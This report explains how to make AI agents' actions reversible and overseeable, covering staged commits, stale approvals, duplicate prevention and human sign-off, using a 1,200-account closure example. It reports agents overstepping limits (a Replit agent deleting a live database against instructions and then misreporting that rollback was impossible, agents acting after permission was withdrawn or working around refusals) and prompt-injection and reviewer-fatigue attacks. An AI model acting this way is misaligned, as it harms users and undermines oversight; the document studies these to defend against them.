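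Restoring only one of several systems can make things worse. Suppose the company restores its database to a checkpoint from before the refunds. The payment provider has already paid out €84,000, but the database shows the customers are still owed the money. An agent that continues from there will try to pay them again. Restoring the checkpoint might also bring back a password or permission that the company has since withdrawn.

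The more actions a task includes, the more likely it is that at least one compensation will fail. To reverse the refunds and deletions for all 1,200 accounts, the company needs 2,400 compensations. If each one works 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them work is about 9% (0.999²⁴⁰⁰). On average, two or three would fail. The recovery software therefore needs to continue past a failed account where it safely can, and give a person a list of the accounts that still need attention.

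### What an agent says about recovery

In July 2025, an agent on the programming platform Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who had told it not to make any changes. The agent told him that a rollback would not work. Lemkin tried it anyway and recovered his data.

The agent generated this statement without attempting a recovery. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have started rebuilding his records by hand, as PocketOS later did while its data was still recoverable. The opposite mistake would be more dangerous, because if an agent wrongly reports that it has restored everything, the company may stop looking until the backup has expired.

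A company can test the recovery before the task begins rather than rely on the agent's word. For the account closures, an administrator could delete a test account, restore it, and check that the login works and that the permissions and payment history are intact. After a real recovery, a separate program should compare the restored records with the saved ones.

### Reversible refunds and deletions for the 1,200 accounts

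The company can make the deletions reversible by splitting each one into two steps. The agent first deactivates the account, which blocks the customer's access but keeps all the data. A separate program deletes the data 30 days later unless someone has objected. The refunds are harder to reverse, because the company can cancel them only within the provider's 24-hour cancellation window.

The company can limit the damage by working in batches. The average balance is €70, so a batch of 50 accounts puts €3,500 at risk instead of €84,000. The program gives each refund its own identifier, deactivates an account only after the provider confirms the refund, and stops after each batch until a reviewer has checked it. If the program waits a full day after each batch, the 24 batches will take more than three weeks. The company might check the first batch slowly and make the later ones larger.

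The first batch could reveal the dry run's mistake of treating 90 customers as dormant because they used only the mobile app. If the company chooses the 50 accounts at random, the batch has about a 98% chance of including at least one of these customers. The reviewer would still have to compare the batch with the app's own records. If the reviewer doesn't, the customers may report the problem themselves. They use the app every week, so most of them will probably try to log in during the 30 days and find that they can't.

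How the company corrects the mistake depends on when it finds out. Within 24 hours, it reactivates the account and asks the provider to cancel the refund. It restores the balance only after the provider confirms the cancellation, because if the cancellation failed, the customer would have the money twice. After 24 hours, it reactivates the account with a balance of zero, since the customer already has the €70. By then, a refund sent to the wrong person is lost unless that person agrees to return it. After 30 days, the company can restore the account only from a separate backup.

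The emails have no such period. If the agent sends a confirmation as soon as it deactivates an account, the message may be wrong an hour later, so the company should hold the confirmations until it decides that the closures will stand.

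## Holding effects back until the whole task is checked

The confirmation emails can wait in an outbox, the queue for outward effects that nobody has approved yet. A staged commit holds back all of the task's effects in the same way. The agent prepares every effect, software or a person checks them all together, and the software then releases or discards them.

### The steps of a staged commit

The runtime that *Cordon* describes works as follows:

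1. **Open.** Cordon ties all the tool calls for one task to a single transaction, even if the agent retries some of them or works over several turns. A change in the agent's authority starts a new transaction.
2. **Prepare local changes.** File edits and deletions go into a shadow copy, which works much like a branch. The agent sees its own changes there, but the real files stay as they were.
3. **Queue outward effects.** Messages and requests to other services go into the outbox. Each entry records the destination, the content, the earlier results behind it and an identifier that prevents double sending.
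4. **Validate.** Cordon checks the shadow copy, the outbox, the origins of the data and the agent's permissions together.
5. **Commit or abort.** If everything passes, Cordon applies the local changes and releases the approved outward effects. Otherwise it discards both. An effect that needs a person's approval stays in the outbox until the person decides.

The condition for a commit is

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*ₜ) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

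Here *T* is the transaction, *E* its outward effects, and *W* and *D* its local writes and deletions. *C*ₜ stands for the constraints at time *t*, namely the user's intent, the agent's authority and the policy in force. Cordon may commit only if the whole transaction satisfies these constraints, no outward effect has left the outbox, and Cordon can still reverse every local change. The constraints depend on time because the user may change the instruction or withdraw a permission while the agent is working.

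The last step is not all-or-nothing, because Cordon can apply the local changes together but can't recall a message after sending it. Before starting this step, Cordon writes a list of everything it is about to apply or release, so that it can determine what is left to do after a crash. If the crash interrupts a command, Cordon leaves the case for a person to resolve, because it can't determine how far the command got.

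The shadow copy covers files and some settings, but not a remote customer database. For the account closures, the company could make the deletions on a database branch and hold back the merge along with the task's other effects.

### What checking everything together can catch

The main example in *Cordon* is an agent that investigates an outage. It reads log files that happen to contain an API key, summarises the failures, writes a note about the repair and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. Each step is an ordinary part of the job. But if the key, or something derived from it, gets into the summary, sending the message will expose it to everyone in the channel.

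Cordon keeps a record of which results came from which earlier ones, known as lineage. In this case it contains the path

log file → summary → Slack message

and one of Cordon's rules forbids any path from a secret to a destination that isn't authorised to receive it. A filter that searches outgoing messages for the key itself would miss a reworded or encoded version. The lineage rule still applies, because it depends on where the text came from and not on what it says. The disadvantage is that it can also hold back a summary that contains nothing secret, and somebody then has to read it and decide.

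Likewise, Cordon could catch the leak of customer records through the finance department's folder only if the company had marked the records as sensitive and the folder as open to outsiders.

A staged commit can also reveal that something is missing. *Mnemosyne* gives the example of a family's Thanksgiving plan. The father's flight is late, so a model rearranges the afternoon's drives and leaves out the one to fetch the grandmother. The new schedule has no formal errors, but Mnemosyne rejects it because an earlier commitment has disappeared without explanation. It also rejects repairs that remove evidence of the problem, such as deleting a failed test. An agent whose refunds to 60 customers had failed could make the task look complete by dropping those customers from the list. A program can catch this by comparing the prepared effects with the original 1,200 accounts.

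In a small pilot, four models proposed 40 repairs to tasks already under way. Mnemosyne accepted 24, rejected 16, and committed nothing that broke its rules. But neither system can detect a problem that its rules don't cover, such as the 90 active customers who use only the mobile app.

### Cordon's test results

Cordon's developers tested it on 45 workflows in which the agent, running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did something risky. They combined nine types of existing defence with five types of risk, including changes to sensitive files, leaked secrets and mass deletions. Without protection, the harmful effect occurred every time. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14 cases before the commit, detected five afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before the commit.

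The perfect score mostly shows that Cordon enforces its own rules. Its developers built the test suite and used the same rules to define violations. They also compared Cordon with their own adaptations of other defences, not the complete products. The results still support the narrower claim that checks on single calls miss harms that arise from several steps.

Limits on how much an agent can delete are difficult to apply to large tasks. In one of the tests, a cleanup command stayed inside the folder it was allowed to change, but Cordon blocked it because it deleted more files than the policy permitted. A similar limit would block the 1,200 legitimate account deletions. If the company raised the limit for this task, the rule would also let the agent delete the wrong 1,200 accounts.

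The developers also compared Cordon's rollback with Git commands in 15 runs of five scripted failures.

| Method | Median rollback time | Median number of leftover differences | Runs that could then continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git's ordinary commands left new, untracked files behind. Cleaning removed them but did not restore changed file permissions. Cordon loses its speed advantage when the measured time includes the failed step, the rollback and the check that work can continue. The median total was 179 milliseconds with Cordon and 100 to 111 with Git, because Cordon does more bookkeeping before anything goes wrong.

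On the 45 risky workflows, the average task took 25.55 seconds without Cordon and 31.35 seconds with it, or 22.7% longer, when every request for approval was granted. These times include the wait for approval. When the requests were refused, the average fell to 23.64 seconds because the agent stopped early. Cordon made little difference to the agent's scores on subsets of two common benchmarks of ordinary work. The score went from 87.5% to 90.0% on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and stayed at 100% on Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks.

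These guarantees cover only actions that pass through Cordon and whose effects it can observe. By default, it blocks network access for commands, and a tool that needs the network can reach only listed addresses. At PocketOS, this might have stopped the agent's request to delete the live volume, but only if the cloud provider's address had not been listed.

### Separating execution from settlement

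Cordon's rules mainly concern what a task's effects are. Atomix, the system built by Mohammadi and colleagues, concerns when they may become final. It separates four events that ordinary agent software treats as one:

1. **Execute.** The agent calls a tool. Atomix records which resources the call reads and which it may change.
2. **Seal.** Once every call has finished, Atomix closes the list. If the agent tries to add another effect after that, Atomix aborts the transaction.
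3. **Check for earlier work.** Atomix waits until no earlier task can still change any of the same resources.
4. **Settle.** Atomix releases the effects it has held back and accepts the others as final, or it aborts.

Sealing matters because approval of a list means little if the list can still grow. The third step uses a marker for each resource, called a frontier, that moves forward as earlier work finishes. If *e*(*T*) is the transaction's place in the overall order, Atomix commits only when

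frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* reads or changes

Suppose one agent is still recording a customer's payment when another agent prepares to close the same account. The closure has to wait for the payment, but closures of other accounts can go ahead.

Atomix holds emails and bank transfers until the transaction commits. It lets reversible actions, such as booking a refundable flight, happen at once and compensates for them if the transaction aborts. Outsiders can therefore see some effects of a task that Atomix later abandons.

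Mohammadi and colleagues tested the gate with 500 emails that should not have gone out, for instance because another tool had failed or a final check had refused the task. Atomix sent none of them, and it sent all 500 emails in a matching set that should have gone out. A system using compensation sent 400 of the invalid emails, and one that returned to a saved checkpoint and retried sent 200. Two other methods also sent none, but needed 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. When the testers deliberately gave the email tool the wrong class, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 invalid emails, so the gate depends on tools being classified correctly.

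Atomix stood out less in recovering from faults. On simulated retail tasks with GPT-4.1, where each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving unwanted effects. Returning to a checkpoint did almost as well, with 16, while the other methods completed zero to two.

Atomix doesn't check whether the effects match the instruction, but developers can add their own check before the commit. It also can't release several irreversible effects as a single unit. If the email service fails after 700 of the 1,200 messages, Atomix keeps a record of which ones went out, so someone can deal with the rest.

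### When an approval is out of date

Holding effects back leaves more time for conditions to change between approval and release. The agent might also end up doing something other than what was approved.

Both problems have occurred in agent products. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security advisories for three such products, all describing flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 cases, nothing had changed since the approval, but the approval did not cover the effect the agent produced. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed, for example because somebody had rewritten an approved script.

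One answer to the first problem is to stage the operation and compare its actual changes with those the reviewer approved. The software in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) does this, and also makes each approval valid only once and only for the current state. In tests on 12 business tasks, it allowed every correct run and rejected the mismatch in all 39 combinations of task and fault, each repeated three times.

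For the second problem, the system has to check the approval again at the moment of the commit. Santos-Grueiro requires one complete justification that is still valid at that point. For the deletion of an account, it would have five parts:

- somebody has approved this deletion and has not withdrawn the approval
- the facts behind the approval still hold, such as the date of the last login
- the earlier steps, such as the refund, have finished
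- the command matches the approved account and operation exactly
- nobody has cancelled the task

The same approval must also pass every part of the check. Suppose a reviewer approves deleting a customer's account, and the customer then logs in, which updates the account's record. A second reviewer looks at the updated record and approves the deletion, but later withdraws her approval. A program that checks each part separately would find an approval that hasn't been withdrawn (the first) and an approval based on the current record (the second), so it would delete the account even though neither approval is valid.

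It isn't safe to leave this check to the agent. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks in which an approval or another relevant fact changed partway through. When the models received a notice in time, three avoided nearly all unauthorised effects and the other two avoided fewer. Without a notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they could have looked up the change. In a separate test, three models tried to publish software to a live system after somebody had withdrawn permission. All 12 attempts succeeded when the publishing service checked only the software and its destination, but the service refused all 12 when it also checked the approval. After 11 of those refusals, the agent continued by publishing to a staging environment for which it had separate permission.

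A strict check can also block work that is still valid. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) therefore uses two measures. The invalid-commit rate is the share of invalid actions that go through, and valid retention is the share of valid actions that go through. A system that refused every action would score perfectly on the first measure but zero on the second.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of check on 16 operations in a PostgreSQL database. In one operation, an agent plans to promote a data snapshot that has passed validation. Another program then changes the snapshot's record, either to add a harmless audit note or to report that validation has failed.

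| Check at the commit | Blocks the action if | Harmless changes that block it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Anything has changed | 100% |
| Record version | The record has changed | 80% |
| Required facts | A fact that the action depends on no longer holds | 0% |

None of the three checks allowed an unsafe change under the conditions the testers wrote down. The third check missed all five additional hazards that the list of required facts left out. It is the least disruptive check, but it depends on somebody knowing which facts matter.

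The check and the change also have to happen as one operation. When testers timed a conflicting update to fall between a program's check of the facts and its change, 45.5% of the program's decisions led to unsafe changes, which was no better than having no check.

In the account closure example, suppose a nightly program adds a marketing label to every customer record. A check of record versions would block all 1,200 deletions the next morning. A check of the required facts (logins, balances, disputes and the approval itself) would block only the deletions of accounts where one of these had changed.

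*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) measures the effects of rechecking as drift increases. It simulates agents that order supplies based on stock records, supplier certificates, spending rules and managers' approvals, with the certificates or rules changing during 0% to 30% of transactions. A strict check rejects an order if anything it was based on has changed, while a more flexible check accepts the order if it is acceptable under the new conditions. At 20% drift, the strict check let 80.1% of orders through. The flexible check let 92.8% through because it accepted 63.8% of the orders affected by drift. Checking added an average of 3.22 milliseconds to each commit, which is negligible next to the seconds a model spends reasoning.

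He and Yu report that the flexible check let no invalid orders through, but one of their examples casts doubt on this. In it, the spending limit falls to 80 and existing commitments rise to 45 while the agent prepares an order for 60. They say the check rightly accepts the order because 60 + 45 ≤ 80, but the sum is 105. Either the figures contain a misprint or the software approved an order above the limit.

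### Preventing duplicates after a crash

The program that empties the outbox can crash too. If it crashes after the payment provider has paid a refund but before it has recorded the payment, the outcome is unknown, just as when an agent never receives the provider's reply. He and Yu point out that an outbox usually guarantees that each message arrives at least once, not exactly once.

The solution is an idempotency key, which works like the identifier on each of Gray's deferred actions. The program creates the key before its first attempt and reuses it for every retry. The receiving service records the keys it has processed. If a key arrives again, the service returns the original result without repeating the action.

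Both sides have to take part, as an experiment in Nexilume Research's *Nexus* (2026) shows. Nexus is a platform for running agents across cloud servers, computers and phones. The testers crashed an agent after an outside service had carried out the third of six steps but before Nexus had recorded the result. They ran each version six times.

| Protection | Duplicate effects across six runs |
|---|---|
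| None | 18 |
| A record of completed steps, followed by a manual retry | 6 |
| The record, plus a service that recognises repeated keys | 0 |

The record alone prevented steps one and two from being repeated. It couldn't prevent step three from being repeated, because the crash came before Nexus had recorded that step. Every run ended with the correct final output, so a reviewer who checked only the output would have missed the duplicates.

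In the test where the crash came after the record, the record cut duplicates from six per run to zero. It added an average of 0.933 seconds to runs without a crash, which otherwise took about seven seconds.

The program should build each refund's key from the task and the account number. If the agent created a new key whenever it prepared a refund, two requests for the same refund would look like two separate payments. A key based on the account would also have stopped the second refund to the 60 customers with two saved payment methods, because both requests would have carried the same key.

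Some services do not recognise such keys. Cordon does not resend a message that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. This is the right choice for a refund, where a duplicate costs money and a person can look into a missing one. For a closure email, the company might prefer to risk a duplicate, because getting the email twice does a customer less harm than not getting it.

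### When the agent needs a reply

An effect can't be held back if the agent needs a response to it before continuing. An agent that asks three suppliers for quotes can't compare them until the suppliers have received its messages and replied. If it negotiates by email, each message depends on the answer to the one before. The outbox would have to release the messages one at a time, which means going back to approving every step.

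Atomix handles this by carrying out reversible actions immediately and holding irreversible ones. When the agent reserves a hotel room, Atomix makes the reservation and returns the hotel's confirmation. When the agent sends an email, Atomix queues the message and returns only an acknowledgement that it is in the queue. This works as long as the irreversible actions come last and nothing depends on their results.

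The agent also has to understand what the acknowledgement means. If it mistakes a queued email for a sent one, it may tell the company that all the customers know about the closures. In He and Yu's system, the agent must not treat an effect as done until it has a receipt from the completed commit.

The refunds show how this limits a staged commit. The deletions depend on which refunds fail, and the agent can't learn that while the refunds sit in the outbox. So the company has to split the task into at least three commits: one for the export, one for the refunds, and one for the deletions and emails. Mohammadi and colleagues similarly recommend a separate transaction for each phase of an agent's work rather than one for a whole long workflow. By the time a reviewer checks the third commit, the first two are final. If the reviewer then notices the 90 customers who use the mobile app, their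 accounts are safe, but the company has already paid out their balances.

Services that let the agent reserve first and confirm later can avoid this problem. If the payment provider could test whether a refund would succeed before paying it, the company could check the refunds and deletions together. The provider has to offer this, because the company can't get a real answer to a request it hasn't sent.

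### Releasing the 1,200 emails in stages

When the company can't check everything before the first release, it has three ways to make mistakes with the emails less harmful.

The first is a cancellation window. After the reviewer approves the emails, they stay in the outbox for another 24 hours, and anyone in customer service can stop them. The "undo send" button in some email programs works the same way, with a delay of a few seconds. Cancelling is complete because nobody outside the company has seen the emails. But the delay helps only if somebody learns something new during it, so the company should use the day to show the list to people who did not prepare it. At the end of the window, the program also has to recheck each account, drop the emails for any accounts that customers have asked to keep, and send the others.

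The second is delayed deletion. Because the company keeps the data for 30 days after it deactivates an account, a single email on the first day can serve as both warning and confirmation by telling the customer that the company has deactivated the account and will delete it in 30 days unless they object. Unlike "We have deleted your account", this is true when sent, and it lets the people most likely to notice a mistake object while the data still exists. The person who gave the instruction should approve the wording.

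The third is to send the emails to a small group first. The group should be random, since the oldest accounts, for example, might include few app users. Suppose the mistake about the 90 active customers is still there, and each of them who receives the email has a 20% chance of complaining within three days. For a first group of *n* customers, the chance of at least one complaint is about

1 − (1 − 0.20 × 90/1,200)ⁿ

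| Size of first group | Active customers who get the email, on average | Chance of at least one complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.75 | 53% |
| 100 | 7.5 | 78% |
| 200 | 15 | 95% |

A larger first group makes the company more likely to hear about the mistake, but more customers receive a wrong email. If the company had thought of the app's records, it could have checked all 1,200 accounts before sending any emails. Gradual release helps with mistakes that nobody thought to look for, and it works best when they are common. If an error affected only 12 customers, a first group of 100 would produce a complaint about 18% of the time.

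Sending to a small group first also protects poorly against disclosure. If a faulty template put one customer's balance into another customer's email, the first 100 messages would reveal up to 100 balances. The outbox should hold the finished text of each message, not only the template, so that a program can check every name and amount against the recipient's account before the first email goes out.

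## Human sign-off before irreversible steps

The refunds and emails in an outbox wait for a decision from someone with the authority to release them. The company has to choose what this person approves, what triggers the request, what the request shows and who may sign it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares how 21 agent products, 59 papers and 26 security add-ons involve people in such decisions. As of April 2026, 15 of the 21 products could pause an agent to ask for approval.

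### What the reviewer approves

Most of these products ask for approval of one command or tool call at a time, which could mean 4,800 requests for the account closures. A request can also cover something larger than a single command or call.

| The reviewer approves | In the account closures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One command | Delete account 4471 | The request doesn't show how the steps fit together |
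| A batch | Delete these 50 accounts | One wrong account is easy to miss among 50 |
| A plan | Export, refund, delete, then email | The agent may not follow the plan |
| Prepared effects | Pay these 1,200 refunds, with every amount and recipient listed | The company must have a way to hold the effects back |
| Wider access | Use the live payment service | The approval covers whatever the agent later does there |

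Programmers already review prepared effects when a coding agent shows them a diff of its edits. The coding agent Devin asks for approval twice, first of its plan and later of the finished code. The same two approvals would suit the account closures. Checking the plan first would keep the agent from preparing the wrong task, and the second approval would cover the actual refunds and emails.

### What triggers the request and what it shows

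Some products ask for approval before every action, which is simple but produces the most requests. Others ask when a command matches a list of dangerous patterns, but this fails when the agent words the command differently, as the reports of damaged files showed. A third approach lets the agent work freely inside an isolated workspace and asks only before it acts outside that workspace. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reports that this cut approval requests in Claude Code by 84%.

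Software can also estimate the risk of each action and request approval only for the risky ones. The research system RTBAS did this and prevented every targeted attack in its experiments, while reducing the agent's usefulness by 2%. Wang and colleagues found no product that had adopted this approach, though OpenAI's Codex comes close by requesting approval only when an action would reach outside its workspace. For the account closures, the company can use the classes of action described earlier, so that the program stops before any refund, deletion or email, whatever the command is called.

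Many products offer an "always allow" button to reduce approval requests. Each click widens what the agent may do without asking, and only two of the products let users narrow it again. If an employee clicks "always allow" on a €5 refund, the agent could then pay out €84,000 with the same tool without asking.

The most common approval requests contain the least information. Some show only a question such as "Allow this action?", and many others show the raw command on a single line. Products show more detail, such as diffs and plans, only for rarer approvals.

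### How often people approve a dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic decided that an automated check would by default replace most permission prompts in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the decision, partly by reporting that users had approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

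The gap between the 97% and the 39% suggests that people think more about plans than about single commands. Most prompts concern harmless commands, and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of those too, so the 97% doesn't prove that users were careless. The 39% doesn't prove that people catch dangerous plans either, since a user may reject a plan just because they want a different design.

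Anthropic found that 62% of users had also reduced the number of prompts they saw, either by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands or by using the mode that skips permission checks. It found that 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

A controlled study gives better evidence of what people miss. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

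Testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Anthropic's classifier, a program that decides which actions to block, stopped 937 of them (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had blocked. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The test left out several things that matter in real approvals. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if the command ran. Each saw only one dangerous command, and it was a line of code rather than a list of payments. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands, and someone who refused everything would have scored 100%. The drop from 17% to 5% may partly reflect who reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get through more. Anthropic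 was also testing its own product, and used the result to justify changing it.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the sessions with the automated check. This comparison is weaker than the controlled study because users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

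Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but the study gives companies little reason to rely on an ordinary permission prompt for that review.

### What practitioners do with permission requests

People who use agents at work describe the same problem. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures may overstate how careful people are because they are self-reported, and the sample consisted of volunteers.

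The interviews suggest why attention fades. One practitioner said that reading every request defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another stops reading altogether when a deadline is three hours away. Several said they no longer looked closely because similar requests had come up so often.

Practitioners try to save their attention for the requests that matter. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. Deletion made 69.2% less willing to approve, and 23.4% said they would never allow it. They also consider whether they could undo the action. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that the prompt state whether an action can be rolled back and how.

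They also warn software makers against treating repeated approvals as a preference. A product that learns from past clicks might learn only that the user was tired or in a hurry.

Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent then stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. In the account closures, a reviewer might refuse to delete an account because of a legal dispute, and the agent might blank out the customer's details instead. Salerno and colleagues suggest separate options for refusing one action and for ruling out the whole approach.

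Setting rules in advance didn't solve the problem of fatigue in one experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno and colleagues, 2026) reports that 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, some of which were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user wanted. One group approved each action, another had an automated reviewer, and a third first wrote four rules of their own. In the initial sample of 94 people, the rules blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2).

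The rules often told the agent to ask, so people still had to decide while the agent waited. People in the rules group then approved 66.8% of the overreach they saw in prompts, compared with 40.3% in the group that approved each action and 46.1% in the group with automated review. These rates are hard to compare because the rules determined which actions people in that group saw. But even in the group with the lowest rate, people approved about two in five requests they should have refused, after far fewer prompts than a long coding session produces.

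Supervising automation for a long time may also weaken the skills that supervision needs, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They draw on a problem that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator has had when something goes wrong. An employee who no longer closes accounts might forget which ones need special care. Much of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from chatbots, so it is unknown how quickly this happens to people who approve agents' actions.

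### When more requests make the outcome less safe

If attention runs out, an extra request can do harm even when the request itself is reasonable. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a reviewer who gets tired. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(*r*_min, 1 − *s* × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

Here *ℓ* is the number of requests so far and *C* is the number the reviewer can handle before getting tired. Each request beyond *C* lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by *s*, until it reaches the minimum *r*_min. Turan sets *s* at 0.02 and *r*_min at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, but the chance falls to 60% at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards.

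Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which he had labelled as needing approval or too dangerous to run. A program gives each action a risk score, and the agent must ask for approval when the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more of the dangerous actions that would otherwise run without review, but also more harmless ones, which take up the reviewer's attention.

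| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When a reviewer with a capacity of 25 sees 80 of the 125 actions, about 35 of the 83 dangerous ones get through, including those that never reached review. If the same reviewer sees all 125, about 47 get through.

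An attacker can exploit this by hiding a malicious action behind 50 routine ones. If the program sends 88% of the routine actions for review, the malicious action is the 45th request, and the reviewer approves it 40% of the time. If the program sends only 26%, the malicious action is about the 14th request, and the reviewer catches it.

These results follow from the curve that Turan assumed, and he presents them as a reason to study real reviewers. The formula leaves out breaks, which might help a reviewer recover. The 125 actions were deliberately difficult, and people may disagree about which ones are dangerous. Three language models playing different kinds of reviewer agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). One rated 87 actions safe, and another rated only 45 safe.

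Results from Anthropic's testers suggest that Turan's model is also much too optimistic. Early in a session, the testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands, which is below the 20% that Turan assumes for an exhausted reviewer. As in the model, reviewers catch more when they receive fewer requests, but sending fewer might raise the catch rate only from about 5% to about 17%, so the requests themselves also need to be better.

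The company can still use the model to estimate what it would gain by choosing which accounts to send for review. Suppose some of the 1,200 accounts are wrong, and the agent asks about each deletion separately. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer would catch about 23% of the wrong ones. If a program instead picked the 50 most doubtful accounts, the reviewer would catch about 87% of the wrong ones among those 50. This would catch more wrong accounts overall as long as the 50 included more than about 26% of them. A random choice of 50 would include only about 4%, so the program needs good grounds for doubt, such as a recent payment or an open dispute.

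### Showing the reviewer what an action will lead to

Some harmful requests look harmless even to a careful reviewer. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains the data the user wanted to keep private.

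They tested whether a different display would help. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four displays. After two practice trials, every participant made 12 decisions, six about harmless requests and six about requests that violated the user's instructions. The tasks involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps.

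The first display was an ordinary prompt with a short description. The second added the exact details of the tool call. The third added the user's original instruction and a full chronological log of earlier steps. The fourth had the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and combined them into a statement of the consequence. In the invoice example, the reviewer read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The reviewer then had to decide whether that broke the instruction.

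| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 10 of 120 (8.3%) | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact tool call added | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 12 of 120 (10.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and log added | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 15 of 120 (12.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 17 of 120 (14.2%) | 33.2 seconds |

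Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, Hossain and colleagues estimate that stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true effect under their model, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. They estimate that approvals of harmless requests fell by 1.7 points, with an interval from a reduction of 10.9 to an increase of 7.5.

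Participants who saw a statement of the consequence also answered more questions about the situation correctly (81.7%, compared with 76.7% for the log and 57.1% for the short description). But they approved seven of 30 requests in which the violation depended on a chain of several steps, the same number as those who saw the log. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

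Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and call it exploratory. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, which must have kept people alert. In ordinary work, unsafe requests would be much rarer, so refusals of harmless ones would matter more. If 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and people refused at the same rates as in the study, they would stop about eight unsafe requests and refuse about 140 harmless ones when the consequence was stated. With the short description, they would stop about five and refuse about 83. People who rarely saw an unsafe request would probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds.

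The statements in the study were always correct. In real use, software has to infer them from a record of the agent's actions, and a confident but wrong statement could mislead the reviewer. Hossain and colleagues tested their own monitoring program on 120 violations. It detected 107, missed seven and reported that it lacked evidence for the other six. It also raised five false alarms on 120 harmless actions.

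They then let the program block actions without asking anyone. In tests of 120 runs with each of two small language models, the number of runs with unsafe effects fell from 52 to six with one model and from 58 to seven with the other. With each model, the agent completed four fewer harmless tasks. They suggest letting the program decide clear cases and sending a person the cases where evidence is missing, with a note of what is missing.

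### Who may sign

In coding tools, the person who approves an action is usually the one who gave the agent the task, so they know best what the instruction meant. But they also want the work finished, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that this person has to supervise the agent while pursuing their own goal.

A company can divide these roles. The manager who ordered the account closures confirms that the plan matches the instruction. Someone in finance releases the refunds, and someone responsible for customer data approves the deletions. Each can judge a part of the task that the others may not understand. As with a saved plan, the agent must not be able to approve its own work.

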